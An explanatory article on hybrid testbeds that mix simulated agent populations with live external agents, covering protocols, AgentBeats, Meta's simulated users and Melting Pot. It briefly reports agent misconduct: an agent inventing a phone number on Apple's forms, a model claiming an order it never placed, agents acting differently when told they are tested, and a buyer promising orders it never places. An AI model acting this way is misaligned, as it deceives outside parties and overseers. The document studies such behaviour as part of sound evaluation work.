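# Hybrid Testbeds for Multi-Agent AI: Testing with Simulated Populations and Live External Agents

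## What a hybrid testbed is

A hybrid testbed is a test environment in which an AI agent interacts with both simulated agents, which the experimenter builds and can restart, and live agents, which other organisations built and run for their own purposes. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by sending messages and using software tools and whatever resources its owner gives it. Simulated agents let the experimenter repeat situations and stage rare ones, while live agents add behaviour that the experimenter's team did not design. "Hybrid testbed" is a descriptive term with no standard definition, and researchers have built few complete examples with language-model agents, so much of the evidence about these testbeds comes from partial cases and other fields.

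### A buying agent and 103 sellers

Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to buy its packaging. Before giving the agent a budget, the company wants to know what prices the agent will get and whether a clever seller can talk the agent into a bad contract. The company sets up a mock marketplace with 100 simulated sellers and arranges for three packaging vendors to connect the sales agents that already serve their customers.

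The buying agent is the *tested agent*, whose behaviour the experiment measures (a group of agents can also fill that role). The 100 sellers are the *simulated population*. The company's engineers wrote the sellers' instructions, chose their models, and can wipe their memories. Each vendor's sales agent is a *live external agent*, which means that it is already running, another party controls it, and the company cannot inspect or reset it. If vendor B's agent learns that the buyer gives way under time pressure, the company cannot erase what it learned. All 103 sellers are *counterparties*, agents that interact with the tested agent and may have different interests.

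All traffic between the marketplace and the vendors passes through a *gateway*, a monitored connection where the company can log every message and block some, such as a purchase order that would legally bind the company. The company may also build a *counterparty model* of vendor B, a simulation of B's sales agent. It can then do a *paired run*, in which it runs the same scenario once with B's agent and once with the model and compares the results.

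### What the test measures

An agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. The buying agent's policy takes in the conversation to date, the catalogue and the remaining budget, and produces the next message or order. Write p for this policy and s for the policies of all the other agents together. The quantity of interest is then

J(p, s) = the expected result of policy p when the others follow policies s.

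The result is a score the company chose beforehand, such as the percentage it saves on list prices minus a penalty for contracts that break its purchasing rules. The agents may act at random, so the same buyer and seller can reach different prices on different days. J is therefore the expected result, averaged over all possible runs. The marketplace's rules also matter, but the notation treats them as fixed.

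A score for p alone would mean little. Suppose a firm bargaining policy bids low and walks away after two refusals. It saves 9% on average against the simulated sellers but only 1% against the three vendors, whose agents let it leave. A patient policy saves 6% against the simulated sellers and 5% against the vendors. On a plain average over all 103 sellers, the firm policy scores higher, 8.8% to 6.0%, because the simulated sellers outnumber the vendors by 33 to one. If the company will be buying from vendors like these three, it should pick the patient policy.

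In a hybrid testbed s has two parts, s = (s_sim, s_live). The company knows s_sim in a practical sense, because it has the instructions, the model versions and the settings that fix the random choices. It can therefore put any simulated seller in any situation and watch the response as often as it likes. It may not be able to predict that response, since sellers built on language models can surprise their own engineers. The company does not know s_live, because it sees only what the vendors' agents did in the negotiations that took place, and a policy also determines what they would do in all the others. If every message from the buyer is one of ten kinds and a negotiation contains six of them, there are a million possible sequences, and fifty test negotiations with vendor B cover at most fifty. B may also update its agent between two runs without telling anyone.

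### Why neither half is enough alone

The company could leave the vendors out and test in a closed simulation. This is normal practice, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes simulation as "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems". According to the same report, a simulation has to contain the environment that responds to the agents, the infrastructure through which they communicate, and instances of all the agents, including their models, prompts and tools. An organisation that runs every agent in its own workflow can supply all of that, but the furniture maker has no instance of vendor B's sales agent and may not even know which model B uses, so it has to build a substitute. It then measures J(p, s′), where s′ is its own guess about the sellers.

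Simulated sellers that a company builds itself also tend to resemble each other. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) points out that most behaviour-oriented studies control every agent with the same base model. Sellers running on one model can have different names and temperaments and still share that model's habits, such as conceding at the same point in a negotiation. A buying agent that exploits such a habit would score well, but the company would learn almost nothing about its real vendors.

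Alternatively, the company could skip the simulation and let the agent spend real money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests roughly like this, in which agents attempt long, messy tasks, mostly in real settings. Researchers run these tests a few times and judge them by reading the logs closely. In one example, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs put the language model Claude in charge of a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. In the paper's own experiment, an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and got it through review and into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

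Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests have drawbacks. Other groups may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents, and changes to the internet affect any comparison over time. Coverage is also limited. A month of live buying shows the furniture maker how the agent handled the situations that arose that month, but not whether it would have resisted a fraudulent seller if none appeared.

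Some of the harm also falls on outsiders. The agent in the App Store experiment made up a phone number for the review process when it filled in Apple's forms. This was minor, but it gave false information to a company outside the experiment.

The experimenter wants three things at once: control, realism and safety. *Control* is the ability to set, repeat and vary the conditions of the test. *Realism* is how closely the test matches deployment in the respects that affect the result. A crude interface may not make a mock marketplace any less realistic in this sense, but sellers who never lie make it much less so. *Safety* means that the test does no harm outside itself. Each of these interferes with the others. Connecting vendor B's own agent adds realism, but the company cannot rewind that agent, and the agent may set aside stock for an order that never comes. Holding back every order at the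 gateway protects B's stock, but if B's agent never closes a deal with this buyer, it may start to treat the buyer as a waste of time.

A hybrid testbed splits the tests between simulated sellers and real vendors, though the conflict remains. The company can use simulated sellers to test fraud, rerunning each case a thousand times without hurting anyone. It can reserve the real vendors for ordinary haggling, where its own guesses about sellers are most likely to mislead it.

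*External validity* is the extent to which a finding from the test holds in deployment. It differs from realism, which is a property of the test itself, and a crude test can still produce a finding that holds. For example, if the buying agent reveals its price limit to any simulated seller who asks politely, it will very probably do the same with real sellers.

### Live, virtual and constructive

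Armed forces have mixed real and simulated participants since long before language models, and they have a vocabulary for it. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* describes systems that combine three kinds of assets in one exercise: live (real people in real places with real equipment); simulated, usually called "virtual" (real people using simulated equipment in a simulated environment); and constructive (simulated people with simulated equipment). A pilot in an aircraft, a pilot in a flight simulator and a squadron that exists only in software can take part in the same battle.

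The scheme is based on whether the person making the decisions is real and whether the equipment is real. Both distinctions also apply to AI agents if we take "real person" to mean an agent that some party actually runs for its own purposes, and "equipment" to mean the marketplace, the money and the goods.

| | Real marketplace, binding orders | Mock marketplace, play money |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own sales agent | Live | Virtual |
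| Simulated seller | No military term | Constructive |

Critics have long complained that the military scheme has no word for simulated people operating real equipment, which is the gap in the table. This case is easy to produce with AI agents, for example by having a simulated seller post offers on a public marketplace. That is among the riskier things an experimenter could do, since strangers may try to buy. Users of the scheme also concede that its categories have no sharp boundaries, because equipment can be realistic to any degree.

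The analogy with military simulation is inexact in two ways. First, "live" in "live external agent" refers to who runs the agent, not to whether money changes hands, so vendor B's agent negotiating over play money is live in the sense used here but virtual in the military one. Second, and more fundamentally, a live military exercise contains no real enemy, which is why the military counts it as a simulation. Soldiers from one's own side or an ally's usually play the opposing force. Vendor B's sales agent, however, works for B inside the test just as it does outside, and the company has no authority to tell it how to behave.

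### Tests that look similar

Several better-known kinds of test resemble a hybrid testbed, and the notation helps to tell them apart.

In a benchmark with simulated users, the experimenter controls all of s. *NEO* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from eBay, which tests language-model agents by holding simulated human-like conversations with them. A probabilistic model steers the course, emotional tone and topic of each conversation so that the test cases vary. The experimenter also controls all of s in Melting Pot, a suite of games that places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. Such benchmarks can be large, varied and difficult, but no outside party influences how the other agents behave.

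A public arena of live agents is the opposite case. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* lists Moltbook and Chirper, two social platforms for AI agents, among multi-agent environments "in the wild". An experimenter who runs the buying agent on such a platform will encounter plenty of behaviour that she did not design, but she controls no part of s and cannot set up a scenario or replay it.

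A digital twin is a model of a particular real system, such as a jet engine or a factory, which its owners keep up to date with data from that system. If the furniture maker built a counterparty model of vendor B and updated it every week from B's latest negotiations, it would have something close to a digital twin of B's sales agent. The twin could serve as one of the simulated sellers in a hybrid testbed, but a testbed with only twins would not be hybrid because it would have no live part.

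Shadow deployment is the easiest of these to confuse with a hybrid, because real vendors take part and exchange real messages. Engineers run the new system alongside the existing one and feed it the same inputs, without acting on its outputs. In the example, a human buyer keeps negotiating with vendor B while the buying agent reads each of B's messages and drafts a reply that nobody sends. Engineers can learn something about p from the drafts. But B replies to the human, so from the second turn onwards the agent is drafting replies in a negotiation that its own earlier drafts had no effect on. J(p, s) depends on how p and s act on each other, which shadow deployment can't show because the agent's replies are never sent.

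### Two hard cases

Suppose vendor B doesn't want outsiders probing its servers, so it sends the company a frozen copy of its sales agent, sealed so that the company can run it but not examine it. The copy is not quite a simulated agent, since the company controls it and can reset it but did not build it. The ability to reset it is what matters for the experiment, because the company can put the copy in the same position a thousand times, or go back to the fourth message and try a different reply, which it could never do with the original. B's policy is now, in effect, in the part of s that the company can query at will.

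So the copy is best treated as an exceptionally good counterparty model. On the day B makes it, it differs from the original only in what the original draws from outside: current stock levels, memories of other customers, and perhaps a human supervisor who steps in on large orders. After that, it becomes increasingly outdated. A test with 100 simulated sellers and three frozen copies is a closed simulation, though probably a better one than most. The copies are realistic enough to show how B's agent haggled in the week it was copied, and the company may well prefer them to live agents for that purpose, but they can't show what B has changed since.

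Now suppose B keeps the agent on its own servers, lets the company connect, and adds a line to the agent's instructions saying that this customer is a test. The agent is still live, since B runs it and the company cannot reset it, but the test may be less realistic. A policy maps observations to actions, and "this is a test" is an observation, so the agent may behave differently than it would with an ordinary customer. It might give discounts freely because nothing is at stake, or follow its rules more strictly because somebody is watching, and it is hard to predict which. The company measures J(p, s) for the s of an agent that knows about the test, and how much that s differs from the one in deployment is an empirical question.

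Leaving the line out would not guarantee realism, because a capable agent may recognise a test without it. B may also have good reasons to insist on the line, such as keeping its stock records accurate. The definition deliberately depends on who controls the agents rather than on how good the test is. It therefore includes a test whose realism is doubtful and excludes the frozen copy, which may be very realistic.

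### The 2026 funding call

On 11 June 2026 a group of funders announced a call worth up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The funders are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the charitable Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government funding agency ARIA, with support from Google.org. Single grants can reach $300,000 in the lower tier and $1 million in the higher one, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Most multi-agent systems today are teams under a single actor, but the funders launched the call because agents of different actors are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure, as the furniture maker's agent meets the vendors' agents. Most safety evaluations still test models in isolation, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI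 safety research* (2026).

The text of the call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, sets out five properties that a testbed should have:

- scalable, to a realistic number of agents and a suitable diversity of tools and knowledge;
- high-fidelity, so that it captures how the most advanced agents behave and not a coarse abstraction of them;
- externally valid, meaning that researchers can state in a principled way under which deployment conditions to trust conclusions from a simulation, and under which not to;
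- safe and secure, so that researchers can study dangerous collective behaviour without releasing it;
- reproducible, so that they can compare different methods.

Testbeds are the first of the call's four research areas, and the funders describe them as addressing "the first major bottleneck". The other areas are the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to identify themselves and make commitments, and the oversight of whole agent populations. The funders argue that progress in any of them is hard to evaluate or compare without realistic and reproducible environments. If two groups each use their own toy market to test a method for spotting collusion between sellers, nobody can tell which method is better. The funders credit earlier work in stylised games and simulated social environments with important progress, but they now want populations of frontier-model agents that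 interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and communication channels.

The funders support this judgement with reasoning, not measurements. Their reasoning is convincing when the aim is to compare methods, but weaker when the aim is to discover what can go wrong, since Kapoor and colleagues and others have found unexpected behaviour in one-off tests that share no common environment.

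Improving one of the five properties can also worsen another. The call describes a trade-off between scalability and fidelity, and suggests smaller models trained to imitate the frontier ones as one way to ease it. Live external agents would add a conflict between external validity and reproducibility. A second research group could follow the furniture maker's procedure exactly and get different answers from vendor B because B had since changed its agent.

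The call invites methods that use data from real deployments to design environments and check their external validity, though it does not require live external agents. A hybrid testbed could supply related data from live agents that interact with the tested agent under conditions the experimenter has partly chosen.

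## How simulated and live agents are connected

The furniture maker's test needs one more program, a *coordinator*, to start the agents, pass messages between them and end the run. This is routine when the company owns every agent, but the vendors' agents complicate nearly every step.

### One run, from start to reset

A run begins with a scenario file, which contains everything the company has chosen in advance. In this scenario, the buying agent needs 20,000 cardboard boxes within ten days and may pay up to 60 cents each. The file lists the model, instructions and stock of each of the 100 simulated sellers, makes seller 41 a fraudster who takes deposits and never delivers, and gives the network addresses of the three vendors' agents. It also contains the scoring rule, which the company should settle before the run because anyone who picks a rule after seeing the results can usually find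 one that the agent passes. *AgentEval* (2026), a system for testing agents that change stored data, also fixes the agent's configuration before the run.

The coordinator then starts the simulated sellers, giving each one its stock, an empty memory and a random seed. If a seller's language model runs on third-party servers, the same seed may not reproduce its replies word for word. The buying agent starts on a clean machine. *CoArena* (2026), which compares agents that operate a desktop computer, creates a new virtual machine for every run.

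Next the gateway admits the vendors. For each one, it fetches a description of the agent, checks that the address belongs to the vendor, presents the company's credentials and sends a test message. If vendor C doesn't answer, the company can postpone the run or go ahead with two vendors. It is better to decide this beforehand too, because a tired engineer deciding on the spot is likely to go ahead.

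The coordinator also has to schedule turns. In the simplest scheme, it shows the buyer the state of the marketplace, waits for a message or an order, delivers it, and waits for the seller's reply. *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (2020) describes a competition, held since 2005, that works much like this. The contest server sends each agent the current state of a game, and the agent replies with an action. Entrants run the agents on their own machines, as they also do in Power TAC, a simulated electricity market.

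If the coordinator waits for every agent to reply, it controls the order of events, but speed no longer matters. A simulated seller that replies in one second gains no advantage over vendor B's agent, which takes forty. The coordinator could instead let the clock run, so that a quick seller may close the deal before B's agent answers. Real markets work that way, but the result then depends partly on how busy B's servers were during the test.

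During the run, the gateway and the marketplace log every message and action with the time. Messages and actions need separate entries because a language model can write "I have placed the order" without placing it. For a simulated seller, the company can also save the full prompt and the model's raw output, but for a vendor's agent it has only what passed through the gateway. After the run, the coordinator computes the score from the marketplace's records of contracts and prices, not from the buying agent's claims.

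To reset the test, the coordinator then restores the marketplace database and wipes the memories of the buyer and the 100 sellers. The vendors' agents keep their memories, though the company can cancel open orders and ask the vendors to release any stock they set aside.

### Two protocols and their gaps

Two open standards save the company from writing most of the special software it would otherwise need for each vendor. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages and tasks between agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed its governance to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data.

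Under A2A, vendor B publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its agent's skills, its address and the login it requires. The buyer's side reads the card, chooses an interface it can use and sends a message. B's agent either replies at once or opens a *task*, which has an ID and a status. In the version that *HADA* (2025) describes, the status can be submitted, working, input-required, completed, failed or canceled. If B's agent needs a delivery address before it can quote, the task moves to input-required, the buyer answers and B's agent resumes work. This loop can repeat without limit, as *A2ABreak* points out, so the coordinator needs its own cap on turns. B's agent returns the quote as an *artifact*, A2A's term for a work product.

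The buyer never sees how B's agent arrived at the quote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one of A2A's design principles. Callers deal only with the declared interface, whether a large language model or a set of fixed rules is behind it, so vendors who won't share their code can still take part.

*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) uses both protocols. An assessor program sends a programming problem over A2A to a coding agent, which may be behind another organisation's firewall, and receives source files as artifacts. It then compiles and runs the code with separate MCP tools. In the packaging test, the marketplace could offer the buyer MCP tools for searching the catalogue and placing an order, while the haggling goes over A2A.

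The standards leave much for the experimenter to settle. A2A links one client to one remote agent, so the company must decide who speaks when among 104 agents. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) adds that the specification doesn't cover how agents find each other's cards. The furniture maker can ask its vendors for the cards' addresses, but checking that a card is accurate is harder because vendors write their own. A client may verify a card's signature, as *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) notes, but the signature only establishes who issued the card.

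Another unresolved question is how to pass along the conversation history. A2A favours short, self-contained messages, so software has to rebuild the context at each boundary between agents, according to *The Cost of a Hop* (2026). If one team resends the whole negotiation with every message and another sends a summary, B's agent may bargain differently with each.

A shared format also doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) credits A2A with a semantic layer through which agents come to understand each other's intentions, but this seems overstated for a negotiation. An A2A message can contain ordinary prose such as "we could do 55 cents", and the two companies have to agree separately on whether that is a binding offer.

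MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool, but the effect of the call depends on whoever built the tool. This is the protocol's main gap, but it is useful to an experimenter. The company can give a play-money order tool the same description as the real one, and the buying agent cannot tell from the interface which one it is using. If an engineer connects the real tool by mistake, the agent's test order will be a real purchase of 20,000 boxes.

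### AgentBeats

AgentBeats is a platform that uses both protocols to bring agents from many developers into shared tests. It addresses a problem caused by the fixed *harness* in most benchmarks. A harness is the software around a language model that supplies tools, manages the conversation history and decides when to stop. A developer who has built a different one must adapt the agent to each benchmark, and the AgentBeats paper warns that the adapted agent may no longer match the one customers use.

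In *AgentBeats*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) propose making the benchmark itself an agent. An *assessor agent* (called "green" on the platform) sets the tasks, runs the environment and computes the scores, and one or more *participant agents* ("purple") carry out the tasks. Both kinds use A2A for tasks and MCP for tools, so one interface replaces two. According to *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), the effort of connecting an agent normally grows with the number of benchmarks, but here its developer implements A2A once. Testing 467 agents on 298 benchmarks would require 139,166 custom adapters, one for each pairing, but only 765 implementations of a common interface, one for each agent and each benchmark.

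An assessment starts with a request that matches roles to network addresses and adds any settings. In the AgentBeats tutorial's debate example, the assessor has two debaters take turns, asks a language model to pick the winner and returns the verdict as an artifact. The furniture maker could list the buyer and the three vendors as participants, and write an assessor that runs the marketplace and its 100 simulated sellers and scores only the buyer.

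One assessor already does part of this. The RDI Foundation's *Tau2 Green Agent* tests customer-service agents for airlines, shops and telecom companies. For each task, it creates a simulated customer, then runs a conversation between that customer, a separately hosted service agent and a set of working tools and databases. The service agent is the one under test, and its only counterparty is simulated. A hybrid testbed would also need a live counterparty.

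Liu and colleagues describe five operation modes for reconciling standardised assessment with practical limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. Whether an owner can keep an agent's code private depends on where the agent runs, and the platform's tutorials describe two arrangements. In one, the owner runs the agent on its own machines and gives the assessor an address, which keeps the code private and lets a live external agent take part. In the other, the owner packs the agent into a container (a bundle of software that runs the same way on any suitable machine) and publishes it. GitHub's servers then run the container in a clean environment, but anyone who can download it can inspect its contents.

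In AgentBeats, the container is the better choice for reproducible scores, but using it means testing a frozen copy instead of a live agent, like the copy vendor B might send the furniture maker. Even the copy may not be completely frozen. The example configuration in the AgentBeats documentation gives the container a key for calling OpenAI's models over the internet, and OpenAI can change those models.

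Cryptography may eventually ease this trade-off between privacy and control. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) and partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute announced a double-blind evaluation, in which a proprietary Gemini model answers confidential test questions inside a protected environment. Enclosing a negotiation with a vendor's agent, its tools and its stock database would be much harder than enclosing one model and a list of questions.

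Liu and colleagues tested their design in two studies. The first was a five-month open competition that drew 298 assessors in 12 categories and 467 participant agents from independent developers. In the second, on coding agents, scores obtained through the common interface agreed with published results, and the study added head-to-head comparisons that were not previously public.

The competition is good evidence that developers can adopt the interface for many kinds of test, but weaker evidence about live counterparties. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) explains that entrants in the second phase built their agents to take on selected assessors from the first. That makes the entrants more like tournament players than vendors with customers. The agreement on coding scores is reassuring, but a coding agent mostly works alone, so the agreement doesn't establish that the platform would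 correctly measure a buying agent whose result depends on how three other companies' agents respond.

### Delays, outages and other problems with live agents

Vendor B's agent may need forty seconds for an ordinary reply and several hours when a manager has to approve a large order. The AgentBeats tutorial recommends timeouts, because one unresponsive agent can stall an entire assessment. But a timeout can bias the results here, because the slow replies are for large orders. Suppose B's agent gives 4% off on eight small orders and 12% off on two large ones, for an average discount of 5.6% per order. A ten-minute timeout cuts off both large orders, so the company will report 4% if it drops them and 3.2% if it counts them as zero. The company can allow more time for large orders, but some runs will then last all day.

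When B's server goes down, the usual remedy is to try again. *AgentCompass* (2026), an evaluation system for many kinds of agent, separates failures worth retrying from completed tasks, so that a crash doesn't count as poor performance. With a live seller, however, a retry can make the buyer order twice if B's agent received the order and only its confirmation was lost. Giving each order a unique number lets B discard the duplicate, provided B's software checks for it. The company might also want to know whether its buyer waits, behaves erratically or goes elsewhere when a seller stops responding, and retrying hides this.

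Silent version changes are harder to handle because nothing visibly breaks. The company can ask B to keep one version running for the length of the test, but after a few weeks the test will be using a version that B's real customers no longer deal with. Without B's help, the company can send the same probe before and after each batch of runs and compare the answers, but it needs many probes to distinguish an update from chance variation. If an update cuts the rate at which B's agent accepts a certain low offer from 50% to 30%, the company needs roughly 90 probes before the update and 90 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. This also means sending B's agent 180 identical requests without ever buying anything.

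An easier precaution is to run the alternatives being compared at the same time. *CoArena* starts both agents in a comparison together, with identical inputs. Similarly, the furniture maker could alternate between its firm and patient bargaining policies throughout the week, so that an update by B affects both. This protects the comparison, though the savings measured for each policy may still go out of date.

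Memory causes the opposite problem, because the test itself changes the agent. The AgentBeats tutorial says that every agent should start each assessment without memory, files or context from earlier ones. Vendor B may be unable or unwilling to wipe its customer records, but the company can use a new customer account for each run, with B's permission. B then always deals with a new customer, so the test can't show how it treats one who has bought from it for years. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating platforms that host service agents, counts correct handling of earlier commitments and unfinished work as part of service quality. AgentBeats claims that its approach directly reflects performance in production, but that is hard to reconcile with a rule that removes the memory a production agent relies on.

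Finally, message limits and cost restrict how many negotiations can be run with a live agent. Suppose B accepts 60 messages an hour and the buyer sends six per negotiation. A thousand negotiations then take 100 hours, or more than four days of continuous running. On AgentBeats, an agent's owner supplies the language model key and pays for its use, and the tutorial suggests a $10 spending limit as a safe start. If each reply from B costs two cents, $10 covers 500 replies, or 83 negotiations.

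The company can offer to pay, which makes it an unusual customer, or spread the runs over more days, which gives B more time to change its agent. It can also save B's replies and reuse them when the same situation comes up. Reuse saves the most money, but a store of old replies is a simple counterparty model, so the company shouldn't count those runs as live.

### The reverse arrangement at Facebook

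The furniture maker builds the marketplace itself and borrows the agents. *WES* (2020), short for Web-Enabled Simulation, describes the reverse arrangement at Facebook, with simulated users on a real platform. In its system, called WW, bots act through the same infrastructure code as Facebook's users but are isolated from them. Some bots try to break the platform's rules so that engineers can find and repair weaknesses before real offenders exploit them.

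Running the bots on Facebook's real code avoids the need for a model of the platform, which a traditional simulation would begin with. Facebook's infrastructure had several hundred million lines of code, so any model would have left out a great deal, possibly including the fault that an offender would use.

The paper distinguishes *platform realism*, the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, from *end user realism*, the degree to which simulated interactions resemble those of real users. A simulation can be high in one and low in the other. A bot that gets a forbidden post past the filter has exposed a real flaw, even if no human would have written that post. Engineers learn much less when no bot gets through, because people may try things that the bots don't. WW belongs in the unnamed cell of the military scheme, though its isolation removes most of the danger to strangers.

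Meta, formerly Facebook, later used simulated users in everyday software testing. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (2024) describes test users on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger that act through all the systems behind the real platforms. A persona determines how often each test user posts, replies or uses other features, so engineers testing Facebook's Marketplace can create a population that mostly lists, buys and sells things. Between November 2022 and August 2023, more than 21,000 employees claimed a test user of their own. This shows that the method was practical at scale, but it is not evidence that the test users behave like people.

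The furniture maker could use the same idea by asking a commercial marketplace for an isolated copy of its site. The furniture maker's simulated sellers would then encounter the site's actual search ranking, payment rules and bugs.

### What to record

With a good record, another team that wants to repeat the packaging test or judge its result can rerun the simulated part and check the scoring of the live part, but it can't rerun vendor B. According to the AgentBeats documentation, the scenario file "fully describes the assessment", which is nearly true when every agent comes in a container. For a live vendor, the file contains only an address. If the second team's buyer sends a different third message, the first team's log contains no reply to it.

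A description of an agent needs to include its harness (the tools and control software around the model) as well as its language model. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. The harness changed the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) per solved task by a factor of up to 40, although success rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points. The harness of a vendor's agent is usually unknown. The *HippoCamp* benchmark (2026) reports ChatGPT's agent mode as a separate setting because the agent's tools and control software are part of OpenAI's product, and the experimenters couldn't fully standardise it against the agents they ran themselves.

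Live agents also make some settings that seem minor important. *AgentCompass* separates settings that change an agent's behaviour from those that affect only execution, such as the number of tasks running at once. This distinction makes sense for agents in containers, but fifty simultaneous negotiations could exhaust vendor B's message limit or set off its fraud checks, so testers should record the number.

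At a minimum, the record of a run should contain:

- the scenario file, the scoring rule and the exact versions of the coordinator and marketplace software;
- the model, harness, instructions, tools and random seeds of the tested agent and of every simulated seller;
- each live agent's operator, address and agent card on the day, any version number the vendor gave, what the vendor knew about the test, and the buyer's earlier dealings with it;
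- the dates and times, the time limits, the message limits and the number of simultaneous runs;
- every message and action with its time, including anything the gateway blocked or altered;
- the state of the marketplace at the start and at the end, stored, as in *AgentEval*, under identifiers computed from the contents so that later changes are detectable;
- every failed, repeated or abandoned run with the reason, and every run in which a model or a saved reply stood in for a vendor;
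- what the company reset afterwards, and what it could not.

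## Building the simulated population

If one packaging seller in 200 is a fraudster, a buyer who negotiates with 50 randomly chosen sellers has a 78% chance of meeting no fraudster. The furniture maker is therefore unlikely to learn from three vendors how its buying agent handles fraud. Simulated sellers can commit fraud whenever a test requires it. They can also create high volume, such as 100 offers within a minute, and particular social conditions, such as a market where most sellers refuse to haggle.

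This works only if the simulated sellers behave as their designers intended and differ from each other in ways that matter to the buyer. Researchers worked on both problems in computer games before anyone built markets of language-model agents.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main historical model, a suite of test games from DeepMind called Melting Pot. The suite tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such agents usually train with each other and may pick up habits that work only with their training partners, so Melting Pot measures how well they do with agents they haven't trained with.

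Each test combines a *substrate* (the game world, with its map, objects and rules) with a *background population* of bots. The agents under test are the *focal population*. In a hybrid testbed, the background population corresponds to the simulated population, and the focal population to the tested agent. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background bots, much as image recognition researchers keep test pictures out of the training set.

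To build a bot, the designers decide how it should behave, write a reward for that behaviour, and train the bot on that reward. This is easier than training a good all-round player because they can use information that the tested agents never get, such as a signal whenever any player eats an apple. For more complex behaviour, they train several simple behaviours and write a short program that switches between them. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, call this kind of bot a "puppet". In the game *Clean Up*, for instance, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but a dirty river slows the berries' growth and cleaning it earns nothing. One puppet in this game cleans the river only if other players are cleaning it.

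Next, the designers train the bots. The bots will have to play with agents they have never encountered, so they train alongside others that are likely to resemble those agents. Finally, the designers watch each bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't do what they built it to do.

Scenarios mix familiar and unfamiliar players in different proportions. In *visitor mode*, the bots outnumber the tested agents, which usually have to work out the bots' conventions and follow them. One scenario puts four tested agents that prefer red berries among twelve bots that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when most of the field is one colour, so the tested agents have to accept green. In *resident mode*, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar bots present. Leibo and colleagues compare the two modes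 to the position of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

Another mode uses no bots and fills every place with copies of one policy. This exposes agents that do well only because others do a different job. The furniture maker could run a similar test by having 20 copies of its buying agent compete for the same boxes.

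The basic score is the average reward per tested agent, leaving out what the bots earn. To compare games with different scales, the designers convert it:

normalised score = (result − worst agent's result) / (best agent's result − worst agent's result).

The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly against the bots in that scenario for up to a billion steps.

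The normalised score can mislead. Agapiou and colleagues found that in a game called *Coins* the random agent did so badly that every other agent looked good. Suppose the random agent scores −200, the tested agent 0 and the best agent 10. The tested agent then gets a normalised score of 200/210, or about 0.95, even though a raw score near zero in *Coins* means that the players have failed to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way while competent bots did the cooking. The furniture maker could also get a misleading score if it graded its buyer against an extremely bad one.

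Testing agents with unfamiliar bots revealed weaknesses that training scores had hidden. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's reward instead of their own. In *Stag Hunt*, where players gain most by cooperating but lose out if their partner doesn't, two types of these "prosocial" agents did about as well as their selfish versions during training. With unfamiliar bots, their scores fell closer to random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But selfish training is not always better, since only prosocial agents did significantly better than random in *Clean Up*.

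The designers can also track what the bots earn to see whether the tested agents profit at others' expense. For example, a buying agent might get excellent prices by promising large future orders that it never places. The company's savings would look good, and the designers would find the problem only in the simulated sellers' accounts.

Melting Pot began with 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and the second version has over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. But its bots move around small two-dimensional worlds and can't argue, promise or lie in words, so the furniture maker can use the method but not the bots.

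### The Concordia contest

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference extended the method to language. It used Concordia, a text-based simulation in which agents describe what they want to do and a *game master* program decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

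The contest had five substrates. In one substrate, two to four merchants haggle over the price of fruit. In three others, friends choose a pub that may turn out to be closed, workers decide whether to strike, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, reality-show contestants play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

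Entrants wrote only the harness. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by using a better one. For two months, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents of 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios with new times, places and co-players.

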